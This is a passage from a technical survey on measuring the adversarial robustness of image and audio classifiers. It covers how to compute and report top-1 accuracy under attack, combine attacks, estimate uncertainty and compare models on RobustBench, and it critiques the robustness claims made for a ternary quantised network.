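In decibels, the same radius is 83.98 dB below the spoken words and 90.97 dB below the environmental sounds. Park and colleagues attribute this 6.99 dB difference to the recordings' energy. They set all recordings to the same RMS level, so the energy differs only because the lengths differ. The ESC-50 clips are five times as long as the spoken-word recordings, and $10\log_{10}5$ is 6.99 dB.

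Clipping samples to the range −1 to 1 after adding the noise lowered certified accuracy on Speech Commands from 92.25% to 80.05%. The reported decibel values imply that the recordings had an RMS level of 1, so many clean samples must already have been outside that range. Clipping therefore distorted the speech itself, about 270 times as much as the noise did.

These guarantees cover very small changes. At the highest noise setting, 92.10% of the Speech Commands clips had a certificate, with a median radius of 0.064. If an attacker spreads a change of that length evenly over a one-second recording with an original level of 0.05, each sample moves by less than one step of a 16-bit recording. Wu and colleagues certified a much larger radius, 0.25, which covers nearly every change within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.002. They had to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and certified only 40%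 of their spoken digits. Because the two tests used very different amounts of noise, this 40% and AudioPure's 84% under attack are not lower and upper bounds for one classifier.

### Why audio results are hard to compare

Image researchers often use a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but the audio studies have no common budget. The table converts their waveform budgets to SNR for speech with a level of 0.05, assuming the attack changes every sample by the full budget.

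| Study | Largest change per sample | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.002 | 28 dB |
| Alzantot and colleagues | 0.0078 | 16 dB |
| Sameek Bhattacharya and colleagues | 0.01 | 14 dB |
| Bulat and colleagues | 0.008 to 0.063 | 16 to −2 dB |
| Sourav Bhattacharya and colleagues | 0.001 to 0.1 | 34 to −6 dB |

All five studies use Speech Commands, but their tasks also differ. Wu and colleagues classify ten digits, Sameek Bhattacharya and colleagues classify 35 words, and others classify ten commands plus "unknown" and "silence". None of the five ranks its classifiers on a shared leaderboard like RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers.

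*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) runs a common set of attacks on many models, but for the related task of telling real speech from synthetic speech. It reports AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random real and fake recording in the right order, and the equal error rate, the error rate when the detector misses fakes at the same rate as it rejects real speech. PGD lowered the average AUC to 0.09 for detectors that take waveforms as input. Converting either measure to top-1 accuracy requires the detector's decision threshold and the mix of real and fake recordings.

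Speech transcription has its own measure, the word error rate, which *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses to tune its attacks. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a system transcribes "turn on the light" as "turn off the lights", its word error rate is 50%, but a classifier that chose the wrong command would score 0 for that recording. Added words can push the rate above 100%, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give top-1 accuracy.

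## Computing and reporting top-1 accuracy under attack

After the attacks finish, the tester has one row of results per test input, with the true label, the model's predicted label before any attack and its predicted label after each attack. Papers calculate accuracy from these rows in different ways, and the results can differ by tens of percentage points.

### What to divide by

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack then breaks 630 of the 900. The classifier still labels 270 images correctly, so its top-1 accuracy under attack is 27%. If $C$ is the clean accuracy and $S$ is the attack success rate on the images classified correctly at first, then

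$$A = C\,(1 - S) = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.27 .$$

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define all three quantities this way. They attack only the images that the classifier gets right. Code that attacks every image and checks only the final label can report a slightly higher accuracy, because an attack occasionally turns a wrong label into the right one.

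The same run can produce five different percentages:

| What the tester counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images still correct | all 1,000 | 27% |
| Images still correct | the 900 correct at first | 30% |
| Images that the attack broke | all 1,000 | 63% |
| Images that the attack broke | the 900 correct at first | 70% |
| Images with a wrong label after the attack | all 1,000 | 73% |

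Only the first is top-1 accuracy under attack. Papers use "success rate" for at least two of the others. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks the sound input of models that combine audio, video and text, counts only questions the model answered correctly before the attack, as in the 70% figure. Cinà and colleagues (2025) divide by all inputs, as in the 73% figure. If a paper reports 70% success and 90% clean accuracy without giving the denominator, accuracy under attack could be 27% or 30%. With 60% clean accuracy, it could be 18% or 30%.

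*SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks classifiers of radar images, calculates the success rate for each class and then averages those rates. Suppose an attack makes a classifier mislabel 45 of 90 tank images and all 10 truck images that it had classified correctly. The class average is 75%, but the attack succeeded on 55% of the images. A class average is useful when rare classes matter, but the formula above requires the overall rate of 55%.

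The success rates of two attacks are not directly comparable if they are computed over different sets of images. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, examined a published comparison of attacks and defences with this problem. Against one defence, an attack named LLC had a 39% success rate, while ILLC, a stronger related attack, had 16.3%. LLC was tested only on the 134 images (out of 1,000) that already fooled an undefended network, but ILLC's rate covered all 1,000. LLC therefore fooled the defended network on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

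A defence can raise accuracy under attack while barely changing the attack's success rate. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose HICAT, a training method that reduces a classifier's reliance on misleading backgrounds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.56% with HICAT and 53.10% with the group's earlier method, DHAT. Clean accuracy was 85.92% with HICAT and 83.95% with DHAT. The formula gives success rates of 36.5% and 36.7%, so AutoAttack broke almost the same share of the images that each network had classified correctly. Nearly all of HICAT's lead in accuracy under attack therefore comes from classifying more clean images correctly.

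A reported drop in accuracy can also be ambiguous, because it can be measured in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. In the example with 1,000 images, accuracy falls from 90% to 27%, which is a drop of 63 percentage points, or 70% of the starting accuracy. A classifier that falls from 60% to 18% also loses 70% of its starting accuracy, but only 42 points. "Accuracy fell by 30%" could mean a fall from 90% to 60% or from 90% to 63%. Reporting accuracy both before and after the attack avoids the ambiguity.

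### Combining attacks input by input

An attacker who can try several attacks on an input needs only one of them to work. Let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if input $i$ keeps its correct label under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The combined accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a s_{i,a} .$$

The minimum comes before the average. Suppose a classifier labels 100 inputs correctly, and two attacks each leave 60 of them correct. The average over the attacks is 60%, and so is the accuracy under the better one. If both attacks break the same 40 inputs, the combined accuracy is 60% as well. If they break different inputs, they break 80 together and the combined accuracy is 20%. More generally, for two attacks that leave accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$ on a classifier with clean accuracy $C$,

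$$\max(0,\ A_1 + A_2 - C)\ \le\ A\ \le\ \min(A_1, A_2).$$

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this combination attack bundling and shows that reporting only the strongest single attack can greatly understate the error rate. If there are $N$ inputs and $N$ attacks, and each attack breaks a different input, the strongest single attack has an error rate of $1/N$, while the combined error rate is 100%. Random restarts are a form of bundling, since each start is in effect a separate attack.

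Luo and colleagues print one column per attack. For HICAT on CIFAR-10, PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps left 61.87%, 61.42% and 61.11% accuracy, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 56.59% and AutoAttack left 54.56%. The average of the five columns is 59.11%, but no sensible attacker would average over attacks. AutoAttack combines its four attacks input by input, so 54.56% is the best single figure. However, the Carlini–Wagner attack may have broken some images that AutoAttack missed. Those two columns and the clean accuracy show only that accuracy under the two attacks together is between 25.2% and 54.56%. The true value is probably close to the top of that range, but only the results for each image would give the exact value.

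The comparison Carlini examined also averaged over different kinds of perturbation limit. By his account, its "60% robustness" means that an attacker who picks a norm at random ($L_\infty$ 50% of the time, $L_2$ 45% and $L_0$ 5%), then picks a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time.

A classifier that uses random numbers can mislabel an input by chance. If it does so 10% of the time regardless of the attack, it has an 88% chance of giving at least one wrong label in 20 attempts. Goodfellow suggests choosing the attacked input that is most effective on average over many runs. The tester should then classify that input again with fresh random numbers and count the new result, unless the threat model lets the attacker keep resubmitting.

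### Top-5 scores, targeted scores and chance

ImageNet papers often report top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest scores. An untargeted attack that moves the true class from first place to second lowers top-1 accuracy but leaves top-5 accuracy unchanged. A targeted attack succeeds under top-5 scoring if the attacker's chosen class is among the top five, which is easier to achieve than making it first. Top-5 scoring therefore makes untargeted attacks look weaker, and targeted attacks look stronger, than top-1 scoring does.

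Jiang and colleagues, whose attack adds a second object to a picture, report some results well and others in a way that could mislead. When the added object belonged to the target class, ResNet-50, which the attack had full access to, ranked that class first for 74.17% of source–target pairs and among the top five for 90.67%. For transfer to other models, the main table gives only top-5 success, which averaged 55.07%. That is about 36 points below the top-5 rate on ResNet-50, but a reader who compares it with the top-1 rate will see a loss of only 19 points. Jiang and colleagues also give a top-5 rate of 82.50% for pairs in which the target class was not already among ResNet-50's top five before the attack. This helps because the added object alone can put the target class in the top five.

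Targeted results can also count attempts instead of inputs. In the 2018 genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, 87% of 4,500 attempts succeeded, with nine target words for each of 500 recordings. A recording resists the attack only if all nine attempts fail. With 585 failures, at most 65 recordings could have resisted, so the attack succeeded on at least 87% of the recordings for at least one target. To compute top-1 accuracy from targeted attacks, the tester combines the attempts on each input and counts the attack as successful if any attempt produces any wrong label.

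Accuracy under attack can fall far below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes. Random guesses don't depend on the input, so changing it can't make them less accurate. An attacker can, however, search for a change to the input that makes a trained classifier wrong. If an attack reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, a stronger attack might therefore reduce it further.

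### Three kinds of variation

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If the inputs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}} .$$

An accuracy of 38% on 1,000 inputs has a 95% confidence interval of ±3.0 percentage points, or 35% to 41%. The margin would be ±9.5 points with 100 inputs and ±1.0 with 10,000. The normal approximation used here fails near 0% and 100%. If the model classifies none of 1,000 attacked inputs correctly, the approximation gives ±0, but a true accuracy of up to about 0.3% (3/1,000) would still be compatible with the result.

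The bootstrap is an alternative that works for other measures too. The tester draws inputs at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the accuracy. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) used 2,000 such resamples for a detector of AI-generated images. The detector's accuracy was 99.2% without an attack (interval 98.3% to 100%) and 82.0% under attack (78.3% to 85.8%). The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of images doesn't explain the drop.

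Both methods assume that the inputs are independent. Jiang and colleagues made their 600 source–target pairs from only 20 source images, combining each with 30 target classes. The formula would give ±3.5 points for the 74.17%, but if some source images are much easier to attack than others, the real uncertainty is larger. Resampling whole source images, each with all its targets, would account for this.

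Retraining the same network from a different random seed also changes its accuracy. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports 54.42 ± 0.73% on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD for a standard adversarially trained network, where the ± is the standard deviation over three training runs. A 95% confidence interval for the average over many runs would be wider, about ±1.8 points, because three runs provide little information. A paper should always state what its ± means.

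Different seeds alone can produce a gap about as large as HICAT's 1.46-point lead over DHAT. If each method had a standard deviation of 0.73 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 points. Luo and colleagues report neither intervals nor a spread over seeds in their main results table. HICAT also led by 0.6 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet and on three more CIFAR-10 architectures, which is better evidence because the same method would rarely come out ahead in every test by chance.

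The attack's own random numbers are the third source of variation. Carlini ran the FGSM code from the comparison he examined, and over 16 runs the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Many of the differences between attacks in that comparison were smaller than that standard deviation. Bundled restarts reduce this variation, and repeating the complete evaluation, restarts included, shows how much remains.

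These intervals do not account for the attack being too weak. A model with an accuracy of 38% ± 3 percentage points under PGD could have 0% accuracy under a better attack.

### Curves and medians

Accuracy at a single ε can hide large differences between classifiers, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* reports two complementary curves instead of single numbers. A curve of accuracy against ε is the best choice when it is unclear exactly how much an attacker can change, or when the ranking of two classifiers might reverse at a larger budget. Luo and colleagues plot accuracy for budgets from 1 to 24 brightness levels, and separately for 10 to 500 attack steps. A weak attack produces a curve that is too high everywhere, and its smoothness can make it look more trustworthy than it is.

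Some papers summarize the curve by the area under it. Cinà and colleagues point out that this area depends on clean accuracy, which makes it unfair for comparing classifiers whose clean accuracies differ.

If the attacker is limited mainly by the number of queries, a curve of accuracy against query count is more informative, but it applies to only one ε and leaves out the resources needed to train a surrogate.

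For attacks with no limit on the size of the change, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting that size instead of the success rate, which should be 100%. The usual summary is the median, across inputs, of the smallest change that fools the classifier. It is less sensitive than the mean to a few very robust inputs, and it can include failed searches as infinitely large changes. But classifiers with the same median can have very different accuracy under attack. Suppose one classifier's five test images need changes of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 brightness levels, and another's need 0, 1, 5, 20 and 30. Both medians are 5, but at a budget of three levels, the first classifier has 100% accuracy and the second 60%. At eight levels, the first has 0% and the second 40%.

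Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report a different point on the curve, the size of change at which the attack succeeds on 90% of images. They measure it as the mean squared error (MSE), the squared $L_2$ length of the change divided by the number of input values. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of vegetable seeds, the MSE fell from 0.000242 to 0.0000432 as the images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. That is a drop from about 4.0 to 1.7 brightness levels per colour value, which fits the paper's conclusion that larger images are easier to attack. The $L_2$ length of the same changes rose from 1.7 to 4.6, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Dividing by the number of values is reasonable when image sizes differ, but a reader who knew only the $L_2$ lengths would conclude that larger images are harder to attack.

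### A filled-in report

Durgule gives enough detail to fill in most of the reporting table below, which covers the small clothing classifier trained on PGD examples at ε = 0.1. The success rates and 95% sampling intervals follow from the published accuracies.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters) and one linear layer, in floating point; training loss half from clean images, half from PGD examples |
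| Test inputs | All 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images; 28 × 28 grey pixels from 0 to 1, with no normalisation |
| Attacker | White-box, untargeted |
| Permitted change | $L_\infty$, ε = 0.1 or 0.2 (25.5 or 51 brightness levels), clipped to the valid range |
| Attack | PGD on the cross-entropy, 20 steps of ε/4, three random starts, worst result for each image |
| Clean accuracy | 86.02% ± 0.7 |
| Top-1 accuracy under attack | 72.98% ± 0.9 at ε = 0.1; 8.35% ± 0.5 at ε = 0.2 |
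| Success rate on images correct at first | 15.2% at ε = 0.1; 90.3% at ε = 0.2 |
| Variation over training seeds | Not given, although Durgule used three seeds |
| Variation over repeated attacks | Not given |
| Other attacks | None |
| Accuracy on saved 8-bit images | Not given |

Filling in the table also shows a weakness in the evaluation. Durgule trained the network on 20-step PGD examples with the same relative step size as in the test. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing only with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness, so another attack might well reduce accuracy below 72.98%.

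A table can't replace the code. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the source code and the exact model they tested, with a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input. They mention that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied in 2018 as they did evaluating them. Without the following details, nobody else can reproduce the number:

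- The exact weights. For a quantised classifier, this includes the bit-widths, scales, zero points, rounding rule and the software or chip that ran it.
- Which test inputs the tester used, and every preprocessing step in order. For audio, this includes the sampling rate, any volume adjustment and the spectrogram settings.
- The norm, ε and the input scale, and whether ε applies before or after normalisation and rounding.
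- The attacker's goal and access, and the query limit if there is one.
- Each attack's software version, loss, number of steps, step size, restarts and random seed, and how it computes gradients through rounding. For a transfer attack, the surrogate's weights as well.
- The denominator, and how the tester combined the attacks.
- How refusals count, if the classifier may decline to answer.
- Whether the final labels come from saved files and the deployed model or from a simulation.
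- A results file with one row per input, giving the true label, the clean label, and the label, size of change and number of queries for each attack. With this file, other researchers can recalculate the accuracy with any denominator, add the results of a new attack and check which inputs it breaks.

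## Comparing models under attack

Two accuracies under attack are comparable only if both classifiers were tested under the same conditions. Published comparisons often vary several conditions at once, and any one of them can change a model's accuracy by more than the difference between the models.

### What to hold equal

The choice of test images can change how two models compare. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-L, an adversarially trained transformer, has 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 random ImageNet images. The same network scores 59.56% on the images that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval is about ±3 points, so chance can explain the difference. But another model with 61% accuracy would rank below Swin-L if the reader used the first figure and above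 it if the reader used the second.

Using the same images for both classifiers also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose classifiers A and B are each right on about half of 1,000 attacked images, including 60 that only A gets right and 40 that only B gets right. A leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1.0 point. If each classifier were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

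*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests every model on the same quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper attributes this to the smaller sample, but it also ran fewer attacks, which could also raise the accuracies. Its results can be compared with one another but not with leaderboard entries.

Preprocessing and resolution should match too. If one classifier converts images to grey and another keeps the colour, the tester should apply ε to the colour image for both and treat the conversion as part of the model under attack. At a fixed $L_\infty$ budget, larger images tend to be easier to attack, so a 32 × 32 classifier may be more robust than a 224 × 224 one mainly because its images are smaller.

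A comparison needs equal norms and budgets, but an attack with the same settings can be weaker against one model than another. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with a different loss. Each model should face the same set of attacks plus any adaptive attack its design calls for, and the comparison should use the lowest combined accuracy for each. Query attacks also need the same query limit and access to surrogates for every model.

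Clean accuracy should appear next to every result, because a classifier that is inaccurate to begin with can show only a small drop under attack. One that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat scores 10% before and after any attack. RobustBench lists a less extreme case, a small network built for provable robustness, whose accuracy falls 12 points, from 44.73% to 32.64%. The leading network falls 20 points, from 93.68% to 73.71%, but still classifies more than twice as many attacked images correctly.

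Comparing a robust network with an ordinary one of the same design shows how much clean accuracy was lost in exchange for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for nearly all of the 186 robust networks it takes from RobustBench. Clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower for the CIFAR-10 networks designed to resist pixel changes of up to eight brightness levels, and 8.5 points lower for the ImageNet networks. About half of the matches across all datasets use a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-10 gap is 7.9 points.

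Size and training data can outweigh the method being tested. The leaderboard lists four networks trained with the method of *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), each on a million synthetic images. In a name like WideResNet-28-10, the first number gives the depth and the second the width:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
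| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |

The largest network scores eight points higher than the smallest without any new robustness technique. Data can matter even more. Another method on the leaderboard reaches 57.09% without added images and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic ones, on networks of roughly similar size. The leaderboard's "extra data" column doesn't count synthetic images, so it lists the leading network as using no extra data even though that network trained on 300 million synthetic images.

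### How RobustBench works

RobustBench began in 2020, when its founders counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness and considered it unclear which approaches worked. It has four main tracks, each with a fixed dataset, norm and ε, and others for ordinary image damage such as blur. AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks described earlier, is the standard test. Leaders on the four main tracks are:

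| Track | Leading network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 (2024) | 95.51% | 87.28% | – |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

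The $L_2$ and ImageNet rows follow Bunzel, who ranks networks by AutoAttack alone.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude designs that often defeat standard attacks without being robust. They also exclude most classifiers with rounded activations, because their exact gradients are zero almost everywhere. Developers of quantised classifiers therefore have no shared leaderboard and choose their own comparison models and attack budgets.

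Adaptive attacks enter the leaderboard from outside. *RobustBench* (2020) invites researchers to submit them, above all for entries that carry a warning that AutoAttack may be unreliable. If a submitted attack does better, its result appears in the "best known" column, which determines the ranking. Four defences that their designers added to existing robust networks show why this is needed:

| Added defence | Original network, best known | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best known |
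|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, the defences seemed to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under the adaptive attacks, each of the four networks scored lower than the one it was built on. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with the average, which creates flat stretches much like those from rounding. The adaptive attacks on it used backward pass differentiable approximation. Attacks on the neural ODE network reused images made on the original network. RobustBench had flagged the neural ODE as potentially unreliable but not MeanSparse, so a missing flag is only weak evidence of reliability.

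The ImageNet leader is also a MeanSparse network. It scores 62.12%, which is 2.6 points above plain Swin-L, but leads of about that size disappeared on the CIFAR tracks. Until someone runs the adaptive attack on the MeanSparse network, plain Swin-L is a reasonable candidate for first place.

### No movement since 2024

On CIFAR-10, the best known accuracy under attack rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, published in 2018, to 65.87% in late 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, then stopped rising. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 2024 leader first in June 2026, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The ImageNet leader is also from 2024.

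The amount of computing that training requires is probably one reason. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training at the scale of the CIFAR-10 leader takes more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and that scaling studies suggest more computing alone won't make classifiers as robust as humans.

Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the usual 8/255, without adversarial training. Their network passes the image through layers of simulated oscillators that synchronise with their neighbours. RobustBench's rules exclude the network because the oscillators start from random states, so the 76.63% comes from AutoAttack's version for random classifiers. The researchers warn against comparing it directly with the leaderboard. They compare it instead with DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model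 and scored 71.29% under the same kind of test. However, Talluri cites a 2025 study in which defences of that type collapsed once the attack computed their gradients correctly. The oscillator network also has a version with fixed starting states. Testing that version with standard AutoAttack and an adaptive attack would show whether the network should rank above the 73.71% result.

### The case against one norm and one ε

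A ranking of models at 8/255 in $L_\infty$ may not hold at other strengths or for other kinds of attack. The accuracies of Durgule's two adversarially trained networks were about two points apart at one budget and 60 points apart at twice that budget. Talluri points to MultiRobustBench, which tests 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. If the attacker can choose the worst case for each model, accuracy falls below random guessing. That result depends heavily on the largest strength included, since a large enough change defeats any classifier, but it shows that a good average can hide a severe weakness.

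Another objection is that designers adapt to the fixed test, as the MeanSparse results suggest. Resistance to small pixel changes is also a narrow goal. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, largely because exactly one classifier in each pair could agree with each person, which fixed the average at 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other RobustBench models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

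RobustBench defends its fixed test on practical grounds. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them, so it restricts which models may enter and runs the same attack on every entry. The rise from 44% to 74% is meaningful only because the images, norm and ε never changed. Without a fixed test, the developers of a new defence can always find a budget at which it wins. This is a good argument for ranking models this way within a track, but someone choosing a classifier for a camera that attackers can cover with stickers needs a test with patches.

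### A ternary network against MLCommons Tiny

Without a shared leaderboard, the value of a comparison between quantised classifiers depends on the conditions the researchers chose. *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2023) compares its own network with two from MLCommons Tiny, a benchmark suite for microcontrollers, and reports average gains under attack of 8.3% on CIFAR-10 and 79.5% on Speech Commands. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, repeats the comparison with different settings.

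A ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, usually multiplied by a shared scale. Rounding every weight from the start makes training difficult, so the 2023 network uses stochastic ternary quantisation:

1. Measure how much error rounding would cause in each part of the network.
2. Choose some parts at random to round, with probabilities inversely proportional to those errors. Parts with errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 have chances in the ratio 4:2:1.
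3. Run a training step with the chosen parts rounded and the others at full precision.
4. Repeat, rounding a growing share, until potentially the whole network is quantised.

The randomness applies only during training. The finished network takes up 410 KB, compared with 4,496 KB for the full-precision version and 281 KB for an all-2-bit version, so some layers probably keep more than 2 bits. The researchers trained it in QKeras, an extension of the Keras framework that simulates low precision during training.

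### Jacobian regularisation in name only

Ayaz and colleagues credit the network's robustness to Jacobian regularisation. The Jacobian $J$ lists how strongly each logit $z_k$ responds to each input number $x_d$, and the method adds a penalty on its size to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\|J(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|J(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_{k}\sum_{d}\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

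For a small input change $\delta$, the gap between two logits changes by at most about $\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F\,\|\delta\|_2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. If the gap is 2 and $\|J\|_F$ is 10, flipping the label takes an $L_2$ change of at least about 0.14. If $\|J\|_F$ is 5 and the gap is still 2, the minimum rises to about 0.28. Halving all the logits halves both $\|J\|_F$ and the gap, which leaves the minimum unchanged, so a small Jacobian helps only if it is small relative to the gap.

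The 2023 paper presents as a theorem that QKeras applies this regularisation layer by layer. The proof relies on two points, that training passes each layer's Jacobian backwards through the network and that a smaller Jacobian norm makes a network less sensitive. But all training by backpropagation uses those Jacobians, and using them to calculate a gradient doesn't penalise their size. The loss listed for the experiments is plain cross-entropy with no penalty term. The same argument would also mean that the full-precision twin is regularised, yet Ayaz and colleagues describe it as having no such defence.

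Training a network to shape its Jacobian may not make it robust. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) is on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Where 8.3% and 79.5% come from

The 2023 accuracies cover CIFAR-10, Speech Commands and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. ResNetv1 and DS-CNN are the MLCommons Tiny networks:

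| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNetv1 | CIFAR-10: ternary | SVHN: ResNetv1 | SVHN: ternary | Speech: DS-CNN | Speech: ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 80.6% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| FGSM | 65.6% | 80.8% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 15.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD | 64.1% | 80.8% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 15.4% | 94.2% |
| Square | 65.5% | 73.6% | 82.1% | 91.7% | 15.1% | 94.3% |
| Boundary | 82.9% | 83.8% | 94.0% | 97.3% | 14.7% | 95.4% |

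The 79.5% is the ternary network's average lead over DS-CNN, in percentage points, across the four speech attacks. The average includes both white-box and black-box attacks, although the abstract could be read as meaning only black-box ones. The ternary network already led by about six points before any attack.

For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 10.2 points, not 8.3. Ayaz and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner and ZOO attacks on that dataset and plotted the results separately. For the average over all six attacks to be 8.3, the lead on those two would have to average about 4.5 points, which fits the drops they describe. The abstract's third figure, 6.5% on SVHN, averages only the Square and Boundary attacks. It leaves out both white-box attacks, under which ResNetv1 was ahead by 0.9 points.

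All three figures are averages over attacks, not worst cases.

### Budgets that were too small, or attacks that failed

For Square, Ayaz and colleagues set ε to 0.6 in $L_\infty$, on pixels they describe as scaled from 0 to 1. At that budget, a working attack would leave at most 10% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set, as with the plain grey images described earlier. Square therefore failed against both the ternary network, which kept 73.6% accuracy, and ResNetv1, which kept 65.5%. However, the 2025 paper gives the pixel range as −128 to 127. If Square ran on that scale, 0.6 is less than one brightness level and the attack could hardly change the images. On either scale, the 73.6% doesn't measure the ternary network's robustness.

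FGSM and PGD also had an ε of 0.6, but in $L_1$, which adds up the changes to all pixels. Spread over the 1,024 pixels of a grey 32 × 32 image, that is about 0.15 of a brightness level per pixel. As expected with such a small change, the ternary network kept its accuracy. ResNetv1's drop of about 20 points is harder to explain. The two networks may have received their inputs in different forms, which could make their effective budgets differ even though ε was the same. Ayaz and colleagues converted the pictures to grey for their own network and don't specify whether ResNetv1 received grey pictures too.

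Neither paper explains how gradients passed through the quantiser or confirms that each attack ran on the network being tested. All the attacks came from the ART library. QKeras normally trains with a straight-through estimator, so ART may have received the estimator's gradients.

The researchers report none of the usual checks for gradient masking, such as an unlimited budget, a different loss, restarts or transfer from the full-precision twin. The accuracies themselves contain warning signs:

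- FGSM and PGD left identical accuracies on the ternary network for both image datasets, so the extra steps achieved nothing.
- Under the Boundary Attack, accuracy was higher than with no attack on all three datasets. In ART, that attack's ε is a step size and doesn't limit the change, so a working attack would have brought accuracy close to zero.
- DS-CNN fell to about 15% under four very different attacks. A common cause, such as a mismatch in how the attack code prepared the recordings, is at least as likely as four equally strong attacks.
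- The Carlini–Wagner attack and ZOO ran for at most ten iterations, which is very few for either search.

The CIFAR-10 attacks used only 100 images. If each accuracy was measured on one such set, the 8.1-point lead under the Square attack is little more than one standard error.

### What changed in 2025

Zakariyya and colleagues attacked the full test sets, which removes the problem of small samples, and changed most of the budgets:

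| Setting | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.6 in $L_1$ | ε = 0.3 |
| PGD | ε = 0.6 in $L_1$ | ε = 32/255, at most 7 steps |
| Square | ε = 0.6 in $L_\infty$ | ε = 0.3, at most 10 iterations |
| CIFAR-10 images | 100 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 result | ternary ahead under all four attacks in the table | ResNetv1 generally ahead |

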